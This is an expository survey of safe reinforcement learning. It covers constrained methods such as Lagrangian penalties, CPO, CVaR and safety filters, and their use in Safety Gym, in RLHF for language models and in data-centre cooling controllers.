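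In the ideal case, the penalty per unit of harm settles at a level where the agent just meets the limit. That final penalty also measures how much reward the agent would gain from a slightly higher limit. If the penalty is 1.5, raising the limit from 25 to 26 would add roughly 1.5 to the reward.

### Why the price oscillates

The penalty weight depends on the sum of all past excesses, so it responds late to changes in the policy. The table shows an invented run with the same limit and step size, starting from a penalty weight of 0.

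| Batch | Measured cost | Change in price | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 45 | +1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 35 | +0.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 15 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 15 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 25 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 35 | +0.5 | 2.0 |

In batch 4 the cost falls to the limit, but the penalty is at its peak, so the policy keeps getting more cautious. By batch 7 the penalty has dropped too far to hold the cost at the limit, and the cost exceeds it again.

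*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reports oscillation or overshoot in most Safety Gym environments. A larger step size made the swings smaller and shorter, but a very large one reduced the reward. The paper's remedy, taken from control engineering, is to add a proportional term to the price, which depends only on the current excess. With a factor of 0.05, this term would add 1 to the price in batch 2 of the example, 0.5 in batch 3 and nothing in batch 4, so the total price would already be falling when the cost reached the limit. In the experiments, the proportional term reduced violations while the reward stayed high.

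Another problem is that the accumulated excess grows very fast when the limit is tight and the starting policy is unsafe. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum with a weighted average. Ten batches with an excess of 20 each add up to 200, while their weighted average never passes 20. But the average shrinks once the excess is gone, so under the paper's formula the penalty weight would return to zero if the cost stayed exactly at the limit. The agent would then have no reason to keep it there.

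### Why the limit holds only late in training

The penalty for harm normally starts at zero, so the agent ignores harm when it begins learning. Achiam and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian method's guarantees apply only to the final policy, not to the policies used during training.

An agent can also start breaking the limit when it learns a new skill. In one run by Achiam and colleagues, the four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. Its harm then rose faster than the penalty weight could increase. They also tried a starting penalty weight of 1,000 on the simplest robot, which kept harm within the limit but could substantially reduce the reward. They doubt that this would be enough in general, because the weight may have fallen again by the time the agent learns something dangerous.

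### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) recalculates the penalty weight at every update instead of carrying the old one forward. It searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is at most d and that differ from the old policy by no more than δ. CPO limits the change because its estimates rely on data from the old policy. They would be poor for a very different policy, which would visit states that those data hardly cover.

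Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact solution of this problem satisfies

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives less weight to costs further in the future. ε is the largest change in expected cost, at any state, from following the new policy for one step instead of the old one.

This bound can be too loose to help. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows the policy to exceed its limit by 140. But if each step has a cost of at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would keep the policy within the limit, but they don't use it because its steps would be too small.

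The working algorithm does not keep even the looser guarantee. An exact solution is impractical for a neural network with thousands of parameters, so CPO uses a straight-line approximation of the cost around the current policy and estimates the slope from sampled episodes. The true cost curves away from that line, and the sample may be unrepresentative, so an update meant to end just below the limit can end above it. When that happens and no nearby policy seems to meet the limit, CPO makes an update aimed only at reducing cost.

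Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin to the agent's cost, based on the predicted probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state. In their tests, this almost cancelled the approximation errors. CPO kept the cost close to the limit through most of training, while a Lagrangian method repeatedly corrected too much or too little.

### The 2019 comparison

Ray and colleagues found the reverse in Safety Gym, where they tested CPO against two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, each with and without a Lagrange multiplier. The table gives averages over the 18 environments that contain penalties, as a share of the result for PPO without the multiplier.

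| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all the excess cost but earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's reward. CPO earned far more reward but left 59% of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks its limit below any agent that meets it, so by their rule CPO did worse than the Lagrangian methods.

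Ray and colleagues blame the gap on CPO's approximation errors and infer that their environments are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the predictor of unsafe states that had served as CPO's safety margin. In the 2017 tests, CPO nearly met its limit even without the predictor, so the omission probably doesn't explain the whole gap. They tuned each method by hand and ran it three times per environment, and they warn that the results may not show any method at its best.

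The averages combine very different results for different robots. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 of PPO's reward with Point and 0.374 with Car, but only 0.054 with Doggo. Doggo could learn to walk and reach its goals without a limit, but it hardly learned the task with one. The same method also did worse in more cluttered environments, averaging 0.153 in the denser ones and 0.509 in the easier ones.

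Ray and colleagues think that standard methods of this kind can't reduce harm during training very much. An agent that neither stores old experience nor builds a model of its surroundings has to keep doing unsafe things to learn about them.

### Newer benchmarks

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a newer benchmark with many of the same tasks. *SafeDreamer* (2023) uses it to test agents that learn a model of their world, one of the research directions Ray and colleagues had recommended. Its tests on Safety-Gymnasium cover five tasks, four with Point and one with Car. Only one task is at the denser level, and none uses Doggo, the robot with which the constrained methods failed in 2019. The robots also have front and rear camera views, which give them more information than the 2019 setup did, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

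*CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, is designed to run quickly. Slow experiments have long been a practical obstacle. Ray and colleagues found repeated runs on all 18 Safety Gym environments so demanding that they suggested a smaller set of six for researchers with limited computing power.

In their survey, Wachi and colleagues list no safety guarantee for several well-known algorithms, including CPO, the two Lagrangian methods in the 2019 comparison and the version with a proportional term. They list a guarantee both during and after training for DOPE, a 2022 algorithm for the same problem.

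### Proofs of zero violation

DOPE belongs to a line of theory that guarantees the agent will never break its limit, even while learning. One of the latest results is in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* by Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), whose agent pursues several goals at once, such as speed and low energy use. They prove that, with high probability, every policy it runs meets its cost limits.

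Their algorithm is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs. Like SafeOpt, it judges safety by the worst value in the estimated range. If the agent estimates that a new policy has a cost of 20, give or take 8, and the limit is 25, it cannot run that policy until more experience reduces the uncertainty to 5 or less.

To let the agent get that experience safely, Li and colleagues assume that it starts with a policy whose costs are strictly below every limit, and that it knows those costs. With a limit of 25, a policy with a cost of 10 leaves 15 units for uncertain actions, while one with a cost of 25 leaves none. SafeOpt similarly needed a first pair of gains that scored above its threshold. Li and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could start from a cautious controller with fixed rules and strict speed limits.

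They also weaken these assumptions. If the agent knows a safe policy but not its cost, it can estimate the cost conservatively and still avoid every violation. If it knows neither, it has to break the limit while it looks for a safe policy, but the total violation stays below a constant no matter how long training continues.

The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, which a robot with continuous sensors doesn't have. Designers could divide each reading into levels, but ten sensors with ten levels each give ten billion states. Learning is also slow. The guaranteed distance from the best safe policy shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

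"Zero violation" still refers to expected cost. Like the average promise in the warehouse example, it allows single episodes whose cost is far above the limit.

### Separating helpfulness from harm in language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People want answers to be both helpful and harmless, but these goals can conflict. Detailed instructions for making a poison may be very helpful to the person who asked. A refusal is harmless, but a model that refuses everything is useless.

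Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2023, treats this as a constrained problem in which the model has to be as helpful as possible while its harmlessness stays above a threshold. The Lagrangian method works as before, raising the penalty for harm while average harmlessness is below the threshold and lowering it while average harmlessness is above it. The threshold also applies to an average, so many harmless answers can offset a dangerous one.

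The Lagrangian method has the same weakness here as in Safety Gym. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the model may fall below the threshold while the Lagrange multiplier is still adjusting. They argue that this matters because people may evaluate, inspect or even deploy a model before its training is finished.

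An alternative to the Lagrangian method adds a barrier term, η · log(m), to the objective, where m is the margin by which the model exceeds its harmlessness threshold and η is a small constant. The penalty per unit of harm is then η/m. With η = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5, 2 at a margin of 0.05 and 20 at a margin of 0.005. It rises as the model approaches the threshold, whereas a Lagrangian penalty rises only after a violation. The algorithm also estimates the margin cautiously and limits the size of each update so that the model can't cross the threshold in a single update.

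Chen and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem and on a language model. Their method stayed above the threshold throughout training. A Lagrangian method repeatedly fell below the threshold but came closer to the best possible reward.

The method works directly from human judgements, which avoids the errors of learned reward models. People compare pairs of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and judge whether single answers are acceptable. As in the zero-violation proofs, training has to start from a model that already meets every threshold by some margin. Chen and colleagues suggest using a model that has been trained on example answers but not yet with RLHF.

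The proof also requires a huge number of judgements. For an error ε and a model with d adjustable parameters, the number grows as ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷, ignoring smaller factors. Halving the error multiplies the first term by 256. With a million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, d⁵ is 10³⁰. This is an upper limit, and the method may need far fewer judgements in practice, but nobody could collect enough for the guarantee to cover a full-sized language model.

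## Training against the worst outcomes instead of the average

A limit on average cost, like the one in Safety Gym, allows an agent a few terrible episodes as long as the rest are good enough. It can even allow the agent to exceed the limit in most episodes. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that twice chooses whether to move. Each move earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1, and the limit is 1.95 per episode. If the agent moves with a probability of 0.9 each time, its average cost is 1.8, which meets the limit. But in 81% of episodes it moves twice, at a cost of 2. The paper's algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, applies the limit to the costliest fraction of episodes instead.

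### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Suppose a robot has a cost of 0 in 95% of its episodes and 400 in the other 5%. Its average cost is 0.05 × 400 = 20, which is within a limit of 25 on average cost. But the worst 10% of episodes have an average cost of 200, eight times the limit, because half of them have a cost of 400 and the other half have a cost of 0.

Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest cost exceeded by at most a fraction α of episodes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction α. This robot's VaR at 10% is 0, because only 5% of its episodes cost more than 0. It would still be 0 if each of those episodes cost 4 million, so a limit on VaR barely constrains the costs in the tail. CVaR does depend on those costs. At α = 100% it is the mean cost, and a smaller α is more cautious.

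Yang and colleagues write CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the VaR. This works for costs that vary smoothly. In the example, though, every episode costs at least the VaR of 0, so their formula would return the mean of 20. (Their tests average the worst episodes directly, which gives 200.) A more general formula, which Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, state for rewards, looks like this for a cost C:

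CVaR(C) = the minimum over η of η + E[max(C − η, 0)]/α

Here the minimum is at η = 0, where the formula gives 0 + 20/0.1 = 200.

Designers could also guard against high-cost episodes by lowering the limit on average cost. If costs can't be negative, CVaR at level α is at most the mean cost divided by α, so an average limit of 2.5 guarantees a CVaR of at most 25 at the 10% level. But that limit would also rule out a robot that incurs a cost of exactly 20 in every episode, even though its CVaR is only 20.

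### How the algorithm learns the spread of costs

WCSAC builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), in which an actor network picks actions and a critic network predicts future reward. SAC also gives the actor a bonus for varying its actions, which keeps it exploring. WCSAC adds a safety critic that predicts future cost. An ordinary safety critic predicts only the mean of that cost, while a distributional critic also predicts how it varies.

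The 2021 version assumes that the cost follows a bell curve, so the critic only has to learn its mean and variance. It estimates both from the cost of the next step and its own predictions for the state that follows. Suppose a step has no cost and leads with equal probability to an empty aisle, where no further cost is possible, or a crowded one, where the future cost has a mean of 40 and a variance of 100. Without discounting, the mean before the step is 20. The variance is 450, of which 50 is the average variance within the aisles and 400 comes from the difference between their means.

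For a bell curve, CVaR is the mean plus about 0.2 standard deviations at α = 0.9, 0.8 at α = 0.5 and 1.75 at α = 0.1. An action with a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 therefore has a CVaR of 14 at α = 0.5 and almost 19 at α = 0.1. A CVaR limit of 15 would allow the action at α = 0.5 but not at α = 0.1.

The policy update replaces the Lagrangian method's mean with the CVaR, both when scoring actions and when adjusting the penalty for harm. An action with low average harm can now rank below others because its harm varies too much.

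### The effect on cost and reward

Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC on a Safety Gym task with one goal, one patch of dangerous ground and a limit of 15 unsafe steps per episode. They trained each method three times and ran the final policies 300 times in total. SAC had no limit, SAC-Lagrangian applied the limit to the mean, and the versions of WCSAC applied it to the worst 90%, 50% or 10% of outcomes.

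| Method | Mean cost | Average cost of the worst 10% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian kept its mean cost within the limit, but its worst 10% of runs had more than twice the cost of the worst 10% from the agent with no limit. Those runs account for 14.2 of its mean cost of 14.3, so the other 90% caused almost no harm. This result is similar to the invented example of the robot with 5% bad episodes.

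At α = 0.1, WCSAC brought the worst 10% just under the limit, and its reward fell to −0.43, a modest loss on a task where random actions earn −20.1. At α = 0.9, it had both a lower cost and a higher reward than SAC-Lagrangian. With only three training runs per method, some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Costs that don't follow a bell curve

A bell curve is a poor description of an agent that is usually harmless and occasionally terrible. The robot with 5% bad episodes has a mean cost of 20 and a standard deviation of about 87. From these two numbers, the bell-curve formula gives the following estimates:

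| Worst fraction of episodes | True average cost | Bell-curve estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 90 |
| 10% | 200 | 173 |
| 5% | 400 | 200 |
| 1% | 400 | 252 |

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, replaced the bell curve with a network that learns quantiles. Given the fraction 0.9, say, it outputs the cost that 90% of outcomes don't exceed. For that fraction, the training penalty for an output that is too low is nine times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the output towards the right level. To estimate the CVaR at 10%, the algorithm averages the outputs for fractions between 0.9 and 1. In the example, the correct outputs are 0 for fractions up to 0.95 and 400 for fractions above it, so the average is 200.

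The first comparison of the two critics used a toy game in which spies gather information and leave traces. In one version, spies who had learned too little after five missions had to retire, so the total costs formed two separate clusters. When the limit applied to the worst 10% of outcomes, only the quantile critic stayed within it.

They then trained ten agents per method on two harder Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 25. The Point robot had to reach goals in one task, and the Car robot had to press buttons in the other.

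| Method | Point: reward | Point: cost of worst half | Car: reward | Car: cost of worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 28.85 | 71.59 | 21.36 | 247.13 |
| Bell-curve critic, limit on worst half | 19.50 | 38.29 | 7.06 | 62.97 |
| Quantile critic, limit on mean | 15.46 | 28.74 | 1.40 | 32.34 |
| Quantile critic, limit on worst half | 9.23 | 22.60 | 0.64 | 20.13 |

Only the last method kept the worst half under 25. It earned 40% less reward with Point and 54% less with Car than the same critic with a limit on the mean. The Car robot earned only 3% of what it could without a limit, so it was safe but nearly useless. A limit on the worst 10% would presumably reduce the reward further, but Yang and colleagues did not try one on these two tasks. They also state that they can't ensure safety during training.

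### Plans that stop being cautious halfway

A plan can meet a CVaR limit at the start of an episode and break it later. Suppose the warehouse lift fails in one shift out of ten, and the robot plans to respond with a short cut that has a one in ten chance of costing 200. There are no other costs. At the start of the shift, the robot has a 1% chance of incurring the 200, so the worst 10% of shifts average 20 and the plan meets a limit of 25. Once the lift has failed, the chance is 10%, and the worst 10% of the remaining outcomes average 200. If the robot recalculated then with the same limit, it would have to abandon its plan.

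WCSAC applies the limit in every state the agent visits, which rules out the short cut. This is stricter than a limit on whole shifts and can reject plans whose overall risk is acceptable. The designers can instead hold the robot to its original plan. For a fixed η, CVaR depends only on the expected cost above η, so a robot that keeps a running total of its costs can plan for it step by step. With this approach, the robot would take the short cut.

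Exponential utility, also called entropic risk, avoids the conflict. It is an older approach, which goes back to Howard and Matheson's risk-sensitive decision processes, and it replaces the mean cost with

(1/β) · ln E[exp(βC)]

The exponential gives large costs extra weight, and β sets how much. For the robot with 5% bad episodes, the result is 24 at β = 0.001, 130 at β = 0.01 and 370 at β = 0.1. Without discounting, costs from earlier in the episode only multiply the expectation by a constant, so the plan that was best at the start stays best. However, a warehouse manager would find β harder to interpret than "the worst 10% of shifts", because the meaning of a value like 0.01 depends on the units of cost.

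### Learning only from failures

Many algorithms optimise CVaR by running a batch of episodes and learning only from the worst ones. At α = 5%, a batch of 400 episodes leaves only 20 to learn from. Another problem is that the discarded episodes may contain the behaviour the agent should learn, which Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) call "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. They found similar limitations in methods with distributional critics.

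In the test maze, the agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts 32 points on average. This path scores better on average, but the long path scores better in its worst 5% of episodes. During training, the standard method took the long path in up to half of its episodes but learned nothing from them, because none ranked among the worst 5%. In most batches, the agent had reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst episodes, so they all scored −32. The method weights each bad episode by how far its score falls below the cut-off, so these identical scores made every weight zero, a problem that larger batches don't solve.

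Greenberg and colleagues propose a method called CeSoR, which makes two changes. First, the agent starts by learning from all episodes and narrows to the worst 5% over the first 80% of training. Second, the method makes difficult conditions more common and reweights the episodes to compensate. For example, if the guard appears in 60% of training episodes instead of 20%, each of those episodes counts a third as much. With only the first change, the agent learned the short path, and with only the second, it still did not learn the long one. It learned the long path when both changes were used.

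CeSoR also did well in a driving simulation, where the agent had to follow an erratic car that occasionally braked hard. Compared with the other methods, CeSoR kept a larger distance and reduced the average loss in the worst 1% of episodes by 28%. But designers need some control over the training conditions to use CeSoR. That is easy in a simulator and harder on a real road, although they can still choose when and where to drive there.

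### Risk-averse and risk-seeking language models

Safe RLHF limits only the average harmfulness of a language model's answers. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) instead concentrates training on the worst results, with a schedule adapted from CeSoR. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues trained the older models GPT-2 and GPT-J to complete film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without abuse. They report better scores than with standard RLHF, especially on the most negative prompts.

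The scores come from automatic classifiers, which don't measure whether a completion makes sense. One prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off after "The acting". The standard model's continuation scored −1.50. The risk-averse model scored 0.69 with a continuation that said the acting was fantastic, which contradicts the rest of the review.

How cautious a model should be depends on its use, since medical advice calls for more caution than creative writing. Liu and colleagues therefore train a single model that takes the level of caution, α, as an input, so that users can change it without retraining. A small network converts α into a blend of several sets of parameter adjustments. They report that the model performs about as well as separate models trained for each level, and that this control is more reliable than stating the level in the prompt. Their objective is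 computed from the worst answers to each prompt but then averaged over prompts, so good results on most prompts can still offset terrible answers to a few.

Other researchers reward risk-taking to make language models explore more. On a maths problem with an automatic checker, wrong answers do little harm and one right answer is enough. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability w, pass@k is 1 − (1 − w)ᵏ. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) treats pass@k as a reflection of the model's ability to explore.

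*RSPO* (2025) describes how to train for this directly, by multiplying the learning signal from a correct answer by k(1 − w)ᵏ⁻¹. With k = 10, this factor is about 9 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and 0.02 for one it solves half the time, so training concentrates on rare successes. This is reasonable when a checker can discard failed attempts, but it would be a bad objective for an agent whose failures do lasting damage.

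### Dangers missing from the data

CVaR protects against chance events that the agent's data or model already includes. Yang and colleagues base it on aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of the environment and the policy, and leave epistemic uncertainty about safety to future work. If a danger occurs in one episode out of 1,000, an agent that has trained for 500 episodes has a 61% chance of never having encountered it. In that case, the critic has no data for learning the danger's cost. A smaller α doesn't help, because the danger is missing from even the worst 1% of the data.

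Scenario-based safety guarantees have the same weakness. Engineers run a finished policy many times and use the number of violations to bound the probability of another. For example, a policy that fails in 0.7% of runs has less than a 0.1% chance of completing 1,000 independent runs without a failure. If a policy does complete them all without a failure, the engineers can be confident that its failure rate is below 0.7%.

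Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use 1,000 runs to calculate a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a violation, and map which states count as safe under each bound. They then train the agent further from starting points that lead to the states where the two maps disagree. This narrowed the bounds from 21–48% to 10–15% on a task where a cart balances a pole, and from 11–41% to 9–18% for a simulated four-legged robot. With ordinary further training, the bounds were 21–43% for the cart and 20–45% for the robot.

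Even after the extra training, the walking robot might break its safety rules in almost one run out of five. The bounds also assume that the sampled runs represent what the agent will meet in deployment. A bound based on 1,000 successful runs on a dry floor isn't guaranteed to hold on a wet one, although Prashant and Easwaran call this assumption trivial.

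## Google's data-centre cooling: checking each action before it is taken

A limit on total cost, whether on the average or on the worst episodes, doesn't specify which individual actions are too dangerous. In a data centre, where overheating can damage equipment, engineers want to check every action before the machinery carries it out. Google used such checks when it let a learned controller run the cooling in several of its data centres, which it announced in 2018.

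### From advice to direct control

The first version only gave advice. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained an ensemble of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. The networks predicted a data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to catch recommendations that would break an operating limit. Managers then decided whether to follow the advice, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

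DeepMind tested the system on a live data centre by switching the recommendations on and off, and reported a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling. The PUE overhead fell by only 15%, because it also includes electrical losses and other waste unrelated to cooling.

The operators learned some new practices from the advice, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but found that applying it took too much work. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the system that replaced it. Every five minutes, it goes through this cycle:

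1. The data centre sends a snapshot of its sensor readings to the controller, which runs in the cloud.
2. Neural networks predict how possible combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The controller discards actions in which it has low confidence and actions that break the operators' safety constraints. From the rest, it picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
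4. The local control system checks that action against its own constraints and applies it.

The local system has a separate set of constraints, so a mistake in the first set won't necessarily affect the machinery. If the controller breaks a constraint anyway, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also take over at any time. The older rule-based control then resumes with a smooth transition, because a sudden change could cause problems.

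Gamble and Gao report that energy efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. They measured it in kilowatts per ton of cooling, which corrects for how much cooling the data centre needed. But a comparison with the past can't separate the controller's effect from other changes, such as repairs or milder weather. They also deliberately confined the controller to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. The gap between 40% and 30% doesn't show how much energy saving they gave up, because the two figures use different measures.

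### Three hours of random settings

The controller needs data on settings that operators rarely use, so someone has to try those settings on a working plant. Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues tried them on the floor of a large data centre (*Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, 2018), where dozens of units, each with a fan and a water valve, blow air over pipes of cold water.

Each fan and valve setting varied at random within a safe range taken from past operation. The change per 30-second step was also limited, because large jumps may wear out the hardware. Suppose a fan has a range of 40% to 80%, may change by at most 5 points per step and is running at 78%. If the random change is +4, the fan goes only to 80%. These limits apply to the settings, not the resulting temperatures, so the method depends on past operation having shown that the range is safe.

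After three hours of exploration, Lazic and colleagues fitted a simple linear model to the data and used it to control the floor for about a day. They did the same with a model trained on a week of ordinary operation, which supplied 56 times as much data but stayed so close to one state that the data contained little about what the fans and valves do. When temperature and pressure were close to target, the average cost in power and water was 110.2 with the exploration model and 117.9 with the ordinary-operation model. Across all conditions, the costs were nearly equal (115.9 and 116.6), though the ordinary-operation model also missed its targets more often. A third model, trained on three hours of settings chosen only because they looked best at the time, did much worse, at 140.4.

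### Trials in two commercial buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe such a system much more fully in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They worked with Trane, a company that provides building management systems, to test a learning agent called BCOOLER on a university campus and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, BCOOLER chose up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps.

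The agent had to respect 59 constraints on its settings and 24 on later sensor readings. A computer can check a setting directly, so the first group was absolute. Checking a future reading requires a prediction, which BCOOLER got from an ensemble of ten neural networks. It generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that met the first group of constraints, then kept those for which

μ + ασ ≤ u

Here μ is the ensemble's average prediction for the reading, σ is the standard deviation of the ten predictions, u is the limit, and the multiplier α was 1. For a lower limit, the signs reverse. This is pessimism about safety, as in SafeOpt, but with a smaller multiplier than the 2 used for the quadrotor.

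BCOOLER normally chose the remaining action with the lowest pessimistic estimate of energy use, μ + ασ. In 5% of its decisions, it explored by picking an action at random, favouring those with a low optimistic estimate, μ − ασ. The table shows three invented actions under a water temperature limit of 45°F.

| Action | Predicted temperature (°F) | Pessimistic temperature (°F) | Predicted power (kW) | Pessimistic power (kW) | Optimistic power (kW) |
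|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.0 ± 0.5 | 44.5 | 500 ± 10 | 510 | 490 |
| B | 44.2 ± 0.6 | 44.8 | 495 ± 30 | 525 | 465 |
| C | 44.5 ± 0.8 | 45.3 | 450 ± 10 | 460 | 440 |

C would save the most energy, but the filter removes it because its pessimistic temperature is above 45. BCOOLER then normally picks A, but favours B when it explores. It makes 288 decisions a day and explores in about 14 of them, and each exploratory action has to pass the same filter.

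An α of 1 leaves a thin margin. If prediction errors followed a bell curve with standard deviation σ, an action that only just passed the check would break its limit about 16% of the time. Luo and colleagues could accept this because the facilities tolerated small breaches of the limits on readings. In one trial they report in detail, BCOOLER met those limits most of the time, at about the same rate as the rule-based controller.

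The same rule-based controller served as the baseline for energy use. It and BCOOLER ran the plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. These savings are smaller than Google's 30% but easier to trust, and Trane had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. Savings were lower on hot, busy days, when the equipment ran near full capacity and BCOOLER had fewer options.

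The constraints sometimes ruled out good actions. Luo and colleagues found that the rule-based controller used several settings that BCOOLER would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed them. They worked with Trane to relax those constraints. They don't estimate how much extra energy the system used because of the constraints, and the trials were too short to test the system's components separately.

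*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these two trials as reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but excludes Google's data-centre system, citing the lack of a public primary source. However, Luo and colleagues, who include DeepMind and Google staff, describe BCOOLER's algorithm as similar to the one used in the data centres.

### Learned cooling in 2026

Phaidra has extended the idea to liquid-cooled AI computers. It reports that in live tests its learning agent cut temperature overshoots by 75–80% compared with well-tuned conventional controllers (Phaidra, 2026). Those controllers react only once the coolant warms up, which takes three to five minutes, so operators overcool the computers as a safety margin. Phaidra's agent reacts to the computers' power use instead. The company says it is working with the cloud provider CoreWeave to extend the system across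 CoreWeave's liquid-cooled machines. All of these claims come from the vendor's press release.

Other projects are at an earlier stage. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes a joint trial that was due to begin in July 2026. Tomorrow's World Today's *New AI Software Could Cut Data Center Cooling Costs By 25%* describes a Penn State controller whose model includes the hardware's operating limits. Its developers tested the controller on a simulated data centre in Houston.

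Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may tell other operators little about their own sites. It still calls Google's 2016 result the industry's best-known benchmark. Efficient sites also have less energy left to save. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 for 2025, so for every 100 units of energy its computers use, cooling and all other overhead use 9.

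### Changing an action as little as possible

The checks in these systems are examples of a safety filter, a component that sits between the learner and the machine and stops or changes dangerous actions. BCOOLER's filter removes dangerous actions from a list. When the settings can take any value, the possible actions can't all be listed, so a filter can instead calculate the safe action nearest to the one the learner proposed.

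Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, do this with a safety layer. It assumes that the cost after the next step depends on the action along a straight line:

next cost ≈ c + gᵀa

Here c is the current cost, a is the list of settings and g is the list of sensitivities, which state how much the cost rises per unit of each setting. A neural network estimates g from the current state, so the line can differ from one state to the next. If the learner proposes a₀ and the limit is C, the safety layer has to solve

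minimise ½‖a − a₀‖² subject to c + gᵀa ≤ C

If a₀ already meets the limit, the answer is a₀. Otherwise the nearest safe action lies exactly on the limit. As in the Lagrangian method, a multiplier λ puts a price on the constraint, which gives the expression ½‖a − a₀‖² + λ(c + gᵀa − C). Setting its derivative with respect to a to zero gives

a = a₀ − λg

Substituting this into c + gᵀa = C and solving for λ gives

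λ = (c + gᵀa₀ − C)/(gᵀg)

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed the limit. When it is negative, the layer sets λ to zero and leaves the action unchanged.

Suppose a machine has a current cost of 0.7, a sensitivity of 2 and a limit of 1, and the learner proposes an action of 0.4. The predicted cost is 0.7 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.5, which is 0.5 over the limit. So λ = 0.5/2² = 0.125, and the safety layer reduces the action to 0.4 − 0.125 × 2 = 0.15. The predicted cost is now 0.7 + 2 × 0.15 = 1, which is at the limit.

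When an action has several settings, the layer makes larger changes to those that affect the cost more. If a second setting has a sensitivity of 1 and a proposed value of 0.2, the predicted cost is 1.7. Then λ = 0.7/5 = 0.14, and the action changes from (0.4, 0.2) to (0.12, 0.06).

The formula handles one limit at a time. If an action would break two limits, correcting for one can leave the other broken or make it worse, so the filter needs a slower general-purpose solver. Dalal and colleagues argue that handling one limit at a time is reasonable for an agent avoiding obstacles, because usually only one obstacle is closest.

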